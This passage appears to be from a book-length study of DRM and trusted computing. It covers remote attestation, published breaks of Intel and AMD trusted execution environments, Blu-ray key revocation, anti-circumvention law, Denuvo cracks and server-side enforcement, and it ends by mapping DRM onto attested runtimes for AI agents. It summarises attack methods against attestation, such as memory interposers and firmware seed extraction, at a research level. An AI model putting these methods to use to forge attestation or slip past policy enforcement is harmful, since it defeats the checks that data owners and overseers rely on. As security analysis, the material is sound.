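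Wei and Xiong specify this model and prove properties of it, but they have not measured it in operation. They assume an attacker who may control web pages, tools, other agents and even the AI model, but not the code that enforces the policy or the ledger that keeps the counts. Their model does not cover recalling information after delivery. The research firm can meet these assumptions on its own server. If the customer runs the agent and the only enforcement code is in the customer's runtime, the firm is again relying on a client-side monitor.

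## Hardware that vouches for its software, and how it was broken, 1999 to 2026

A publisher cannot tell remotely whether a customer has altered the client software it supplied. From 1999, computer makers worked on hardware that would make such tampering harder and show a publisher which software a machine was running. They planned it for PCs, and critics objected that it would work against the PC's owner. Later versions ran on rented servers, and researchers broke several of them between 2022 and 2026.

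### The plan for a trusted PC

An industry group, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, proposed its design in 1999. Microsoft followed in 2002 with a design code-named Palladium, according to *Trusted Computing*, a Purdue University thesis on the protests against both. The alliance later became the Trusted Computing Group and included Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD. The alliance's design added a security chip, known as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), to the motherboard, and IBM sold laptops with an early version from May 2002. Palladium was the software that would use such hardware. England, Lampson and colleagues explained in *A Trusted Open Platform* that Microsoft wanted programs to be able to protect themselves from everything else on the same machine, including the operating system. England also co-wrote the paper on the darknet.

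Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, an essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes four features that the new hardware would provide:

- Memory curtaining stops programs from reading one another's memory. Even the operating system cannot read a curtained program.
- Secure input and output gives a program a protected path to the keyboard and the screen, so that other software cannot record what passes along it.
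- Sealed storage encrypts a file with a key that depends on both the program and the computer. A different program cannot open the file, and neither can the same program on another computer.
- Remote attestation gives a distant party a signed report of the computer's software, as in the 2008 design for medical records.

Together these would close most of the gaps in the research firm's viewer. A customer with a debugger could not find the market report's key in curtained memory, and a screen recorder would capture nothing. Attestation, which Schoen called "the linchpin of DRM policy enforcement", matters most, because without it the customer could request the report with a program that ignores the licence.

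A camera can still photograph the page, and a customer can still restore an old copy of the count, which the viewer would unseal just like the current one. To stop customers from reusing old counts, the hardware also needs a counter that can only increase.

### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose the research firm will send its report only to a machine that runs the firm's own viewer, unaltered. The details differ between chips, but the exchange works roughly like this:

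1. Measure the code. As the viewer loads, the hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of it, called a hash.
2. Add fresh data. The firm sends a random number, so that the customer cannot answer with an old report. The viewer creates a new pair of keys and passes the public one to the hardware.
3. Sign the measurement. The hardware signs the hash, the random number and the public key with an attestation key, which depends on a secret inside the chip. The chip maker issues a certificate for this key.
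4. Check the signature. The firm follows the certificate back to the chip maker, compares the hash with that of the genuine viewer, and checks that the machine's firmware has no known flaws.
5. Release the secret. The firm encrypts the report's content key with the viewer's public key and sends it.

The signed report therefore has this form:

report = Sign(attestation key; H(code), firmware version, random number, viewer's public key)

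Here H is the hash function. Stefik's trusted systems had a similar exchange, but it proved only that the other machine held a certain private key. Attestation also shows which program holds the key. But an owner who extracts the attestation key can sign the hash of the genuine viewer while running something else, and the firm cannot detect this.

The hash also identifies a program without showing that it is safe. A genuine viewer with a bug that lets customers copy the text still passes every check.

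### A machine that works against its owner

Microsoft was interested in this technology partly because of DRM. Redmond Channel Partner's *Palladium* (2003) reported that the idea for Palladium came from the company's digital rights team. *Palladium summary?*, a July 2002 post to a cryptography mailing list with notes on Microsoft's position, adds a commercial reason. Publishers could already get DRM on closed devices such as consumer electronics, and Microsoft thought the PC would lose out if it offered none. The company wanted the use of DRM to be voluntary.

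Roger Needham, who directed Microsoft's research in Europe, made a more general case for restricting users. He argued that nobody wants the seller of a used car to be able to turn back its odometer, so the odometer has to be protected against tampering by the car's owner. Designers of DRM for PCs likewise have to treat the user as an adversary.

The story about Needham comes from Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist and critic of the new hardware. (James Anderson, who proposed the reference monitor, was a different person.) In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) argued that the hardware would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner "to whoever wrote the software it happens to be running". He expected software companies to use this power against competitors. For example, a law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office might need a signed permission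 from each of a thousand clients before it could open their protected documents in another word processor. He also thought courts would order the deletion of defamatory documents on every computer that held a copy. Owners could switch the chip off, but they would then lose access to the keys to their protected files.

Schoen thought that trusted computing offered real protection against viruses and intruders, and objected mainly to attestation. Some banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers with another browser set it to identify itself as Microsoft's. This would no longer work if the bank could demand a signed report from the hardware. Supporters answered that nobody had to provide such a report. Schoen replied that people would have little choice once the services they needed refused to deal with them without one.

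In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen proposed letting an owner who was physically present make the chip sign a report with values of the owner's choice. A virus could not do this, so attestation would still reveal changes that the owner did not know about. An employer that owned its staff's computers could still check them. But the override would remove any protection that depends on restricting the owner, including DRM, the prevention of cheating in online games, and calculations on strangers' computers that nobody can falsify. The members of the Trusted Computing Group resisted the idea, but EFF (2004) pointed out that the group had acknowledged in its own design principles that the chip could shift the balance of power on the PC.

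Both sides were describing the same property. With an owner override, the research firm's customer could run an altered viewer and report the genuine one, so the firm would learn nothing from the check. Without the override, the firm can enforce its limit of five readings, but a software company can use the same mechanism to lock out a rival's word processor. No technical compromise could allow one use and prevent the other, because the hardware cannot distinguish fair restrictions from unfair ones.

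On the PC, Microsoft later used the TPM for BitLocker, which encrypts the disk to protect the owner's data from thieves. Film studios instead got hardware protection for their films through the processor.

### PowerDVD and the machines nobody updated

Anderson had expected the security functions to move into the main processor, which would make them harder to attack. Intel did this with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a processor-protected area meant to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine and from its operator. A program places its sensitive part in an "enclave". The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks the operating system from accessing it.

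CyberLink used SGX in a later version of PowerDVD, the program from which Landy had captured a decrypted film in 1999. This version played Ultra HD Blu-ray discs and kept the disc keys in an enclave. CyberLink's server required an attestation report before it supplied any keys. *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers obtained the keys anyway in 2022.

The researchers used a computer with an outdated Intel processor and extracted its attestation key through Foreshadow, a publicly known flaw that Intel had already fixed in newer firmware. With the key, they could sign their own reports and run CyberLink's code outside any enclave, where they could study it. The server could not distinguish this from a genuine enclave and sent the disc keys, which would let anyone play the films without SGX.

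Intel's attestation service marked such machines as out of date, but PowerDVD accepted them. Fixing a processor flaw usually requires updating the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, and few people do this. CyberLink had already limited its market to people with SGX, and rejecting everyone with old firmware would have shrunk it much further. The film studios would have faced a similar problem if they had cancelled a DVD player's key.

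Even careful customers often had to wait for fixes. SGX.Fail examined six well-known SGX flaws and found that computer makers took almost two months to release patches. Some products got a patch before the flaw became public, while others got one several months later or not at all. Intel also delayed marking unpatched machines as untrustworthy, to give manufacturers time. For two flaws that became public in August 2022, it planned to do so in March 2023, then changed the date to November 2022, though many popular servers and desktops would not have the fix until January 2023.

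This delay exposed Secret Network, a blockchain service that promised private transactions. Every computer in the network held the same master key in its enclave. The researchers bought an inexpensive vulnerable PC, joined by following the ordinary instructions and extracted the key, which could decrypt every transaction since the network began. Within days of hearing about it, the developers stopped new computers from joining. About 4 percent of the computers that had joined by then were potentially vulnerable. The developers could introduce a new key for future transactions, but they could not make old ones secret again if somebody else had already taken the original key.

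SGX.Fail recommended using SGX to make attacks more difficult, but not as the only defence.

### From enclaves to whole servers

Intel discontinued SGX on consumer processors, partly for performance reasons, and TEEs became mainly a server technology. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, several of which share one physical server under the control of a program called a hypervisor. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of an entire virtual machine so the hypervisor cannot read it. Nvidia offers a comparable mode for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Customers can run ordinary software in such a "confidential virtual machine" without dividing it into enclaves, and some developers now run AI agents this way.

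Attestation works as before, with a longer chain of signatures. On an Intel server, one enclave creates the attestation key, and a second enclave signs it with a key specific to that processor and its firmware. Intel issues a certificate for the second enclave's key. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement and notes that the second enclave is itself an SGX enclave. If an attacker gets the second enclave's key, no report signed by that processor can be trusted.

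The move to servers also weakened the memory encryption. SGX on consumer processors could protect 512 megabytes, while the server version had to protect up to a terabyte. To achieve this, Intel gave up the checks that would detect somebody altering encrypted memory or putting back an old copy of it. It also adopted deterministic encryption, which has the form:

ciphertext = E(key, memory address, data)

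If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears both times, so someone who can watch the memory can tell when a value recurs, without decrypting anything. The consumer version varied the encryption with every write, so equal values looked different. AMD's server encryption is also deterministic.

Recurring values can be enough to reveal a program's secret keys. A digital signature involves many small calculations that depend on the private key, and each one reads a value from a table in memory. An observer who recognises which entry the program reads at each step can reconstruct the key.

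### Three attacks on server memory

An attacker with physical access can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that used one. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, identifies deterministic encryption as a major shared cause of at least two of them, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM made a protected and an unprotected memory address refer to the same physical location, so the attacker could reach protected data through the unprotected address. WireTap only observed memory traffic. It cost under $1,000 and took less than 45 minutes to extract a key that could sign false SGX reports, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.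 The WireTap researchers used a false report to join Secret Network's test network and received its master secret.

In *TEE.fail*, which followed in October, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the method to newer servers with DDR5 memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the server's operator already has. Anderson had predicted in 2003 that attacks on such hardware would become more difficult and expensive, until only well-funded opponents could manage them.

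Chuang and colleagues took attestation keys from Intel servers with all updates installed, which Intel's service classed as fully trusted. With these keys, they could sign a report for any software running without TEE protection on any processor. In one demonstration, they combined a false Intel report with a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer, so that GPU work passed Nvidia's attestation while running without protection. The programs they exposed this way included a chat interface for a language model. In another demonstration, they showed that the operator of a server in BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, could read its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

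AMD had recently added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it did not stop the interposer, which reads the memory directly. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest servers.

Intel told the group that an update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors, so the flaw will remain for as long as the servers are in use. The broadcasters could at least send their subscribers new cards.

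### Whom the hardware is meant to stop

The chip makers did not treat this as a failure of their products. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats an earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

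Whether this answer is reasonable depends on who the attacker is. Suppose a hospital rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud company. The hospital worries about other customers on the same server, criminals who break into the hypervisor, and perhaps a curious administrator working remotely. The hardware is designed to stop all of them. The hospital loses little if the hardware does not also resist physical attacks, because the cloud company guards its buildings and would lose far more than any patient record is worth if an employee were caught attaching devices to customers' memory.

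The research firm's position is different if its customer opens the market report on a server in the customer's own office. The firm wants to restrain the customer, who operates the server and can physically tamper with it. Intel and AMD excluded such attacks when they designed their server TEEs, which were meant for data centres and relied on the operator for physical security. Chuang and colleagues found this mismatch in many of the systems they examined, because blockchain projects had used the TEEs so that nobody would have to trust the operator.

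A TEE can still be useful against a hostile operator if the data is not worth much. A customer who wants a sixth reading of one report will probably buy another licence before learning to attach an interposer. An attack becomes more worthwhile if the firm uses attestation to protect its whole archive, or if a skilled attacker sells access to others. With one stolen key, an attacker can sign attestation reports for any number of fake viewers until someone notices and revokes the key.

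### A root secret on AMD servers

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, which appeared in May 2026, Shen and Qin used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Chip makers therefore could not dismiss the attack as physical. Milan was the first generation with SEV-SNP.

AMD had designed these keys to survive flaws in old firmware. Each processor contains a secret root seed, and each firmware version has a security number between 0 and 255. The processor hashes the root seed repeatedly to get a seed for each version. In simplified form:

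S₂₅₅ = root seed

Sᵢ₋₁ = H(Sᵢ)

Firmware with security number 3 gets an attestation key derived from S₃, which is the root seed hashed 252 times. Suppose attackers find a flaw in that version and learn S₃. They can hash it again to get S₂, S₁ and S₀, but they cannot reverse the hash to get S₄. AMD can then release a corrected version with number 4, and a renter who requires number 4 or higher will reject any report the attackers forge.

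This defence mattered because Milan had a flaw that AMD could not remove, in code that the factory writes permanently into the chip. The flaw let an attacker run unauthorised code on the small security processor that signs the reports. AMD disclosed it in 2021, changed the firmware and raised the security number. An attacker could still go back to the old firmware, but would get only the old version's seed.

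From there, Shen and Qin found a way to recover the root seed. AMD had stopped software from reading the part of the chip where the seed is stored, but not from writing to it, and write access was enough to work out the seed. Anyone who has the seed can calculate the key for every version, including versions AMD has not yet released. Researchers had previously extracted the same kind of seed by disturbing the processor's voltage, but that generally meant opening the server.

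The attacker needs full administrative control of the server and the ability to replace its firmware. AMD includes such an attacker in its security model, which treats the hypervisor and the BIOS as hostile. A cloud administrator might therefore be able to carry out the attack without entering the data centre, which would put the hospital at risk as well as the research firm.

AMD told Shen and Qin that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That is a weak answer, since AMD had introduced the versioned keys so that an old flaw would not undermine updated servers. Newer AMD generations check their firmware in a way that blocks the attack's first step. A policy owner could refuse all reports from Milan servers, but would then turn away their honest operators too.

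### Proving where a machine stands

If physical attacks are out of scope, a policy owner needs to know that the machine is somewhere they are unlikely to happen, and attestation does not show this. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, but at the time of the Ritual engineer's survey it did not sign their Intel attestation reports. Somebody could run the same firmware on an Intel server in a basement and produce a report that looks as if it came from Google's data centre.

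Rezabek and colleagues proposed adding a second signature, from the cloud company. Their system takes one report from the TEE and another from a TPM that the cloud company has certified. Both contain measurements of the same virtual machine as it started up, and the policy owner checks that these match. Without this check, an operator could run the program at home and forward a TPM report from a rented cloud machine.

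Several simpler schemes certify the individual processor. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* lets any organisation sign a certificate for the unique number of each processor it looks after. The policy owner compares this number with the one in the attestation evidence, a check that took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. The check also limits the use of stolen keys, because each key comes with the chip maker's certificate for its processor. A key taken from a processor in a basement therefore cannot sign for one in a data centre.

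The schemes differ mainly in who vouches for the machine:

| Scheme | Who vouches | Evidence | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | An attestation key that AMD issues for that company | AMD |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | A signed certificate for the machine's number | Intel |
| Rezabek and colleagues' design | The cloud company | A certified TPM tied to the virtual machine | Intel, in the prototype |
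| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | A shared register, with people who inspect the hardware | Any with a unique number |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation | A signed certificate for the processor's number | Intel, AMD and Arm |

All of them replace trust in the operator with trust in whoever guards the machine. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the data centre as a disinterested third party with a reputation to lose. The certificate does not prove that the guards do their job, and it cannot stop an administrator in a certified data centre from using a software attack like the one on Milan.

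Government demands for data are another limit. The Ritual engineer notes that in 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and bar the recipient from disclosing the demand. A cloud company that received one could hand over what it can reach without telling its customer. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, called removing the host from the trust boundary a "bad" threat model. In Glaze's view, the technology is meant to make it too expensive to force a cloud company to disclose its customers' data.

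The blockchain networks had the strongest reason to rely on attestation alone, because they were meant to let anyone run a server. After the attacks of 2025, every network that published a response either already had other controls on who could join or added them.

The research firm could use a location proof if its customer agreed to open the market report on a rented server. The customer would choose when to read it, the cloud company would keep the customer away from the hardware, and the firm would check signatures from both the chip maker and the cloud company. This would come closer to enforcing a limit of five readings than any viewer on the customer's own PC, provided that the count was also protected against rollback. A customer who used a server in its own office could still send a valid attestation report, but nobody independent could confirm that the customer had not tampered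 with the memory.

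## How rights management adapted: updates, law and servers, 1998 to 2026

Publishers kept using DRM even though attackers repeatedly broke its client software, because they found ways to limit the damage from each break. They learned to replace keys and code quickly, and they lobbied for laws against the tools that pirates made. Software companies eventually stopped giving customers the program and ran it for them on a server.

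### How Blu-ray cancels a player's keys

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) appeared in 2005 and protected Blu-ray discs and their short-lived rival, HD DVD. Unlike CSS, it let the studios block one player from all future discs without affecting other players.

Every AACS disc carries a list of encrypted copies of a media key. A player uses its device keys to decrypt one of these copies, then combines the media key with an identifier from the disc. The result unlocks the title keys that decrypt the film. To revoke a player, the licensing body changes the list on new discs so that the player cannot decrypt any of the copies.

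The list has to stay short even when there are millions of players. AACS arranges the players in a tree, as Eurocrypt did with pay-TV cards, but each of its keys belongs to a group that excludes some players. With eight players, for example, one key is for every player except 3, and another is for players 5 to 8 except 6. Each player can calculate the key of every group it belongs to. Revoking player 3 takes one copy of the media key, encrypted with the key for every player except 3. Revoking player 6 as well takes two copies, one for players 1 to 4 except 3 and one for players 5 to 8 except 6.

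In general, revoking r players takes at most 2r − 1 copies, however many players exist. Revoking a thousand players would take at most 1,999 copies of 16 bytes each, or about 32 kilobytes on a disc that holds up to 50 gigabytes. But each player has to store more keys. In a tree with n levels below the top, each player stores n(n + 1)/2 keys, from which it calculates the others, and one more key for discs that exclude nobody. A tree with 22 levels below the top would have room for about 4.2 million players, each storing 254 keys.

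Eurocrypt cards had to receive new group keys over the air, but a Blu-ray player may go years without a connection, so each new disc carries everything the player needs.

### Keys from software players, 2006 and 2007

AACS, like CSS, had to work on PCs, where a program held the keys, so nobody had to break the cipher. According to *Full AACSess*, Batori's conference talk on AACS and its successor, the first unlicensed decryption tool appeared less than a year after the design became public. A programmer known as muslix64 released it in December 2006, and over the next few weeks people found the keys to individual films in the memory of a running player.

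In February 2007 somebody published one of the group keys, which engineers call processing keys. The licensing body had not yet revoked any player, so all the discs on sale used the same group, and this key opened them all.

In April the licensing body revoked the keys of WinDVD, one of the player programs. Its users had to download a free update before they could play new discs, which was a nuisance but much cheaper than replacing a DVD player. The first discs with the new revocation list came out in late May, and a new processing key was on the internet before the end of the month. An update that repaired a player also gave attackers a new copy to examine, and Batori describes how people then regularly extracted new keys from sources such as software updates and the firmware of the PlayStation 3.

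Revocation did not protect discs people already owned, which the old processing key still opens, or films people had already decrypted. As in pay-TV, it also worked only if the licensing body knew whose keys the attackers had used. For the second version of its system, the body kept the design secret and required PC players to use Intel's SGX, which researchers also broke.

Companies that dealt with their customers online could repair their DRM more easily. Microsoft hid the key-handling code of Windows Media Player in the Windows error handler one month and in an obscure device driver the next. Apple upgraded iTunes whenever a program appeared that unlocked its songs. *Copyright and DRM* says that such methods can work moderately well if capable and motivated people maintain them, but that very often they don't.

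### Laws against circumvention

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US Congress passed in 1998, forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and distributing tools for doing so. The studios used this law against the magazine *2600* over DeCSS. A 2001 European directive required member states to pass similar rules. Circumvention can therefore be illegal even for someone who has bought the work and never shares it.

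Seltzer observes in *Infrastructures of Censorship and Lessons from Copyright Resistance* that the law works better against companies than against pirates. In the United States, courts stopped 321 Studios from selling its DVD-copying program in 2004, but anyone could still download free software that did the same. A manufacturer that wants to sell a DVD player has to take a licence from the industry and accept its restrictions. CSS therefore kept some of its value to the film studios even after it stopped being a technical obstacle, since it still gave them a say over what companies could build.

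Attempts to suppress a leaked key could spread it further. In 2007 the AACS licensing body demanded that websites remove the processing key. On 1 May, users of the news site Digg posted it so many times that the site gave up deleting it.

The DMCA also affected people who had no interest in piracy. In 2001 a team led by Edward Felten at Princeton withdrew a conference paper on weaknesses in music watermarks after a recording industry body threatened legal action. They published it later that year. Printer companies used similar technical locks to control the ink market, and Lexmark sued a company under the DMCA for selling chips that made refilled cartridges work. An appeal court lifted the resulting ban in 2004, but *Copyright and DRM* still lists printer refills and the repair of broken devices among the activities that anti-circumvention laws have stopped.

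Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the ban on circumvention. One in 2010 allowed people to "jailbreak" their smartphones, or remove the locks on what software they can install. But Seltzer points out that an exemption covers only the act of circumvention, not the distribution of tools for it. Owners could legally jailbreak their phones, but others could not offer them a program or service to do it, so the exemption was of little use to owners who were not programmers.

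### Sony's XCP

In 2005 Sony BMG sold music CDs with a copy-protection system called XCP. When a customer first put such a CD into a Windows PC, a licence agreement appeared, and the PC ejected the disc if the customer declined. If the customer accepted, XCP installed a rootkit, a program that conceals itself from the operating system's own tools. The software intercepted every access to the CD drive and prevented other media players from playing Sony's music.

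XCP hid any file whose name began with a certain string of characters, so virus writers could hide their own programs by naming them the same way. Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, found the rootkit on a PC and described it publicly on 31 October 2005. A Princeton student had already discovered security flaws in Sony's CD software but delayed publishing them for several weeks to ask lawyers about the DMCA. Microsoft classified XCP as malware and removed it from customers' machines, and Sony BMG recalled the discs. XCP itself later turned out to contain code that infringed other people's copyrights.

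Sony handled this unusually badly, but other companies faced the same problem. A client that restricts a PC's owner must also stop the owner from inspecting, altering or removing it. Without special hardware, it has to rely largely on the same methods as malware, which security software is designed to detect. By the 1990s, antivirus programs were already flagging ordinary copy protection because it used the operating system in unusual ways.

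### What a few weeks of protection are worth

Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by Irdeto, sells anti-tampering software to game publishers such as EA, Ubisoft and Capcom. Its customers know that crackers will probably defeat it. In 2001, Dodd had hoped that delaying crackers by two months would protect much of a game's sales, but he could not measure the effect. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, later tried to measure it.

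Volckmann studied 86 games with Denuvo released on the online store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Crackers broke the protection on some games within days, while on others it lasted for months. If this timing is more or less random, comparing the games' revenues shows how much revenue a crack costs. In TweakTown's *Piracy can reduce sales revenues by 20%*, Volckmann describes the method as exploiting "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports some support for this assumption, since crackers were no faster with expensive or well-reviewed games. Volckmann had no sales figures and estimated them from user reviews and player counts, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

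The loss depended heavily on the date of the crack. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives these figures:

| When crackers defeat Denuvo | Estimated loss of revenue |
|---|---|
| Week of release | about 20 percent |
| Six weeks after release | 5 percent |
| Twelve weeks after release | close to zero |

If a game would earn $50 million with its protection intact, a crack in the first week would cost the publisher $10 million, while a crack after six weeks would cost $2.5 million. That delay would be worth about $7.5 million, before subtracting Denuvo's fee. Reports of the average loss range from 15 percent in heise online to 19 percent in Slashdot. All 86 games used Denuvo, so the comparison does not measure how many people refused to buy a game because of it. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove the protection after twelve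 weeks and might gain customers who dislike DRM.

At least one publisher dropped Denuvo sooner, two months after the game's launch, according to TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026).

### Denuvo in 2026

By then, Denuvo had become much less reliable at delaying cracks. At the end of 2025, crackers developed a bypass that runs a hypervisor beneath the operating system. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) explains that the hypervisor intercepts Denuvo's security checks and answers them itself. Better obfuscation would not prevent this, just as it would not stop a customer from giving the research firm's viewer a false date. TechSpot reported that crackers had bypassed big releases such as *Resident Evil Requiem* within hours. In PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*, the crackers said they had bypassed every Denuvo game except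 those for virtual reality. Irdeto said in March 2026 that it was working on updated versions.

Volckmann's figures suggest that a crack this early would cost a publisher around a fifth of a game's revenue. The real loss may be smaller, because users of the bypass have to switch off Windows security features and let a stranger's software control their PC. Other cracks avoid this by patching Denuvo's checks directly. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that an anonymous cracker called voices38 released five of these cracks in one day in September 2026.

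Denuvo sued voices38 in California that month over 26 games. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them, but the DMCA lets anyone harmed by circumvention sue. Besides damages, it asked for an order against cracking any game it protects, including future ones. Even if Denuvo never finds voices38, such an order would make it easier to have accounts and download links removed.

Denuvo knew the cracker voices38 only by a Discord identifier, a Reddit account and seven Steam accounts. In October it asked the court for permission to demand the details behind them, Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker ‘voices38’, Reveals Crypto Transactions*. *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that by 28 November the company's requests had not revealed the cracker's identity, and that it planned to try cryptocurrency services and internet providers next.

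Record companies had faced a similar problem identifying defendants when, from 2003, they filed complaints against more than 30,000 file-sharers. Seltzer notes that they first had to get names from internet providers, and that some early cases targeted grandmothers without computers and dead people. Sky could plant a spy with Chris Cary because he had a sales office, but a cracker who works alone and sells nothing openly is harder to find.

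The lawsuit may still have deterred others. A group behind the hypervisor bypasses shut down in September after one member cited legal action as a concern, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026).

### Music sales without DRM

The music industry provides evidence on what happens when publishers give up DRM. EMI removed DRM from its entire download catalogue in 2007, while Sony, Universal and Warner did not finish doing so until 2009. Laurina Zhang used this gap in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2014) to compare sales of similar albums with and without DRM. The data covered monthly sales of 5,864 albums by 634 artists from 1992 to 2011.

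Digital sales rose by 10 percent after EMI dropped DRM. The gain came from low-selling albums, and sales of bestsellers did not rise. Zhang first put the increase for low-selling albums at 30 percent, and the later journal version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* puts it at 40 percent.

Zhang's explanation is that people discover unfamiliar music when friends share it. To test this, Zhang looked at artists such as Al Green, who had released albums with both EMI and another company. If people discovered Green through a shared EMI album, some of them should also have bought his albums from the other company, which still had DRM. Sales of these artists' less popular albums at other companies did rise, which a better product at EMI cannot explain by itself. Low-selling albums in jazz and classical music, which people seldom pirated, also gained more than those in hip hop.

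The two studies are compatible. Most of the games in Volckmann's study had just come out, and a crack gave people a free copy while interest was highest. The albums in Zhang's study were often years old and little known, and their songs were usually available on unprotected CDs, so DRM on the downloads prevented little copying. Biddle and colleagues predicted in 2002 that a seller would probably earn more without DRM. That was correct for most of a record company's catalogue, but it probably isn't for a new game in its first few weeks.

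### Keeping the program on the server

Ross Anderson wrote in the 2008 edition of his textbook that software as a service "may be the ultimate copyright protection or DRM for software". The program runs on the seller's computers and the customer uses it over the internet, so a customer with a debugger cannot remove a licence check from the code or restore an old usage count from a backup. In the 2020 edition, *Copyright and DRM* reports that the software industry has converged on this model since the early 2010s.

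Software companies moved license enforcement online gradually. They first designed products that contacted the company's website for updates or other data, and monitored the serial numbers that customers registered. If thousands of copies were registered under the same number, somebody was probably selling counterfeits. Regular security updates, which Microsoft began in 2003, made it riskier to run an unlicensed copy that might not receive them.

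How much a server protects depends on what it sends out. In many online games, the server runs most of the game's logic, so the company can give the client away without worrying about copies. But shooting games typically send every player's position to every client and rely on the client to hide opponents behind walls. Cheats alter the graphics software to make the walls transparent. The company can try to protect the client, or it can search the server's records afterwards for players with suspiciously good results. Withholding the positions of hidden players would prevent this cheat, but network delays make that difficult in a fast game.

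Streaming services are in a similar position. A server can check that a subscriber has paid before starting each film, which is simpler than managing licences on the subscriber's disk. But the subscriber's device must still receive and decrypt the film, so the service still uses DRM to prevent copying. The usual systems are Google's Widevine and Microsoft's PlayReady. PlayReady replaced the Windows Media system in Windows 10. Both Widevine and PlayReady have a stronger version that decrypts films in protected hardware and a weaker one that decrypts them in ordinary software. Services commonly send only lower-resolution video to the weaker version, so pirates who break it get a less valuable copy.

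This reliance on the client has affected who can make a web browser. *Copyright and DRM* says that since 2017 browsers have needed a licence for Widevine to show services such as Netflix. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was the last major browser maker to accept DRM. It did so because it concluded that most of its users would otherwise switch browsers. In 2020 Google stopped supplying Widevine to open-source browsers.

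Besides losing the ability to copy, customers of a service cannot keep an old version they prefer or work offline. The seller may hold all their data, which makes it hard to leave. A streaming company also has a record of every song a subscriber has played. The law sets some limits on how sellers use this power. In 1993 an English court convicted the director of a software company whose program froze unless customers regularly entered a new code. He had withheld the code to force a customer to pay a disputed bill.

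### Documents in one cloud

In 2003, Microsoft tried to offer DRM to ordinary document owners with its Information Rights Management product. An employee could send an email that the recipient could read but not copy, and that would vanish after a month. Microsoft hoped to enforce this through trusted computing hardware on every Windows PC. But companies disliked being tied to Microsoft, and Microsoft could not get the necessary parts of the operating system to work.

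Similar controls are now easy to provide within Office 365 or Gmail, because the provider's servers hold the document and control who can open it. They remain too hard to apply across providers. If a law firm on Microsoft's cloud sends a document to a client who uses Google's, the client gets either a guest account on Microsoft's system or a copy that Microsoft no longer controls. The lock-in that Anderson feared from trusted computing in 2003 has come from providers' servers instead, and *Copyright and DRM* remarks that this has left people not far from where trusted computing might have taken them.

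The provider can usually read the documents too. In 2020 Microsoft launched "double encryption" for banks and other regulated businesses, which keeps the content keys on the customer's device. Anderson considered it an open question whether this would stop an FBI agent with a secret warrant from reading documents on Microsoft's cloud.

The research firm could put its market report in such a system and give the customer a guest account. The system, rather than the client, would then count the readings and enforce the expiry date, whereas revocable keys and anti-circumvention law strengthen a client that the firm still has to rely on. The customer could still copy pages from the screen. If the customer mainly wants to know how its prices compare with the market, the firm could go further and sell answers to such questions without sending the report.

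## Attested runtimes for AI agents run by someone else, 2025 to 2026

Many customers will want their own agent to read the market report alongside their sales figures, which they would not send to the research firm. The firm then cannot just sell answers from its server. It has to put the report into an agent runtime that the customer operates. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used attestation to let outsiders check such runtimes, although most were guarding against someone other than the customer.

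### The runtime in the place of the player

The parts of a DRM system have fairly close counterparts in an agent system:

| In DRM | With an AI agent | In the research firm's case |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Agent runtime and the model it calls | The customer's agent |
| Film or song | Data, and credentials for fetching more | The market report, and a password for the firm's archive |
| Licence | Policy | Five readings, no passing on, deletion after 30 days |
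| Content key, sent to a genuine player | Data or credential, sent to an attested runtime | The report, sent after a check of the customer's machine |
| Recording of the screen | Paraphrase or summary | An email listing the most important prices |

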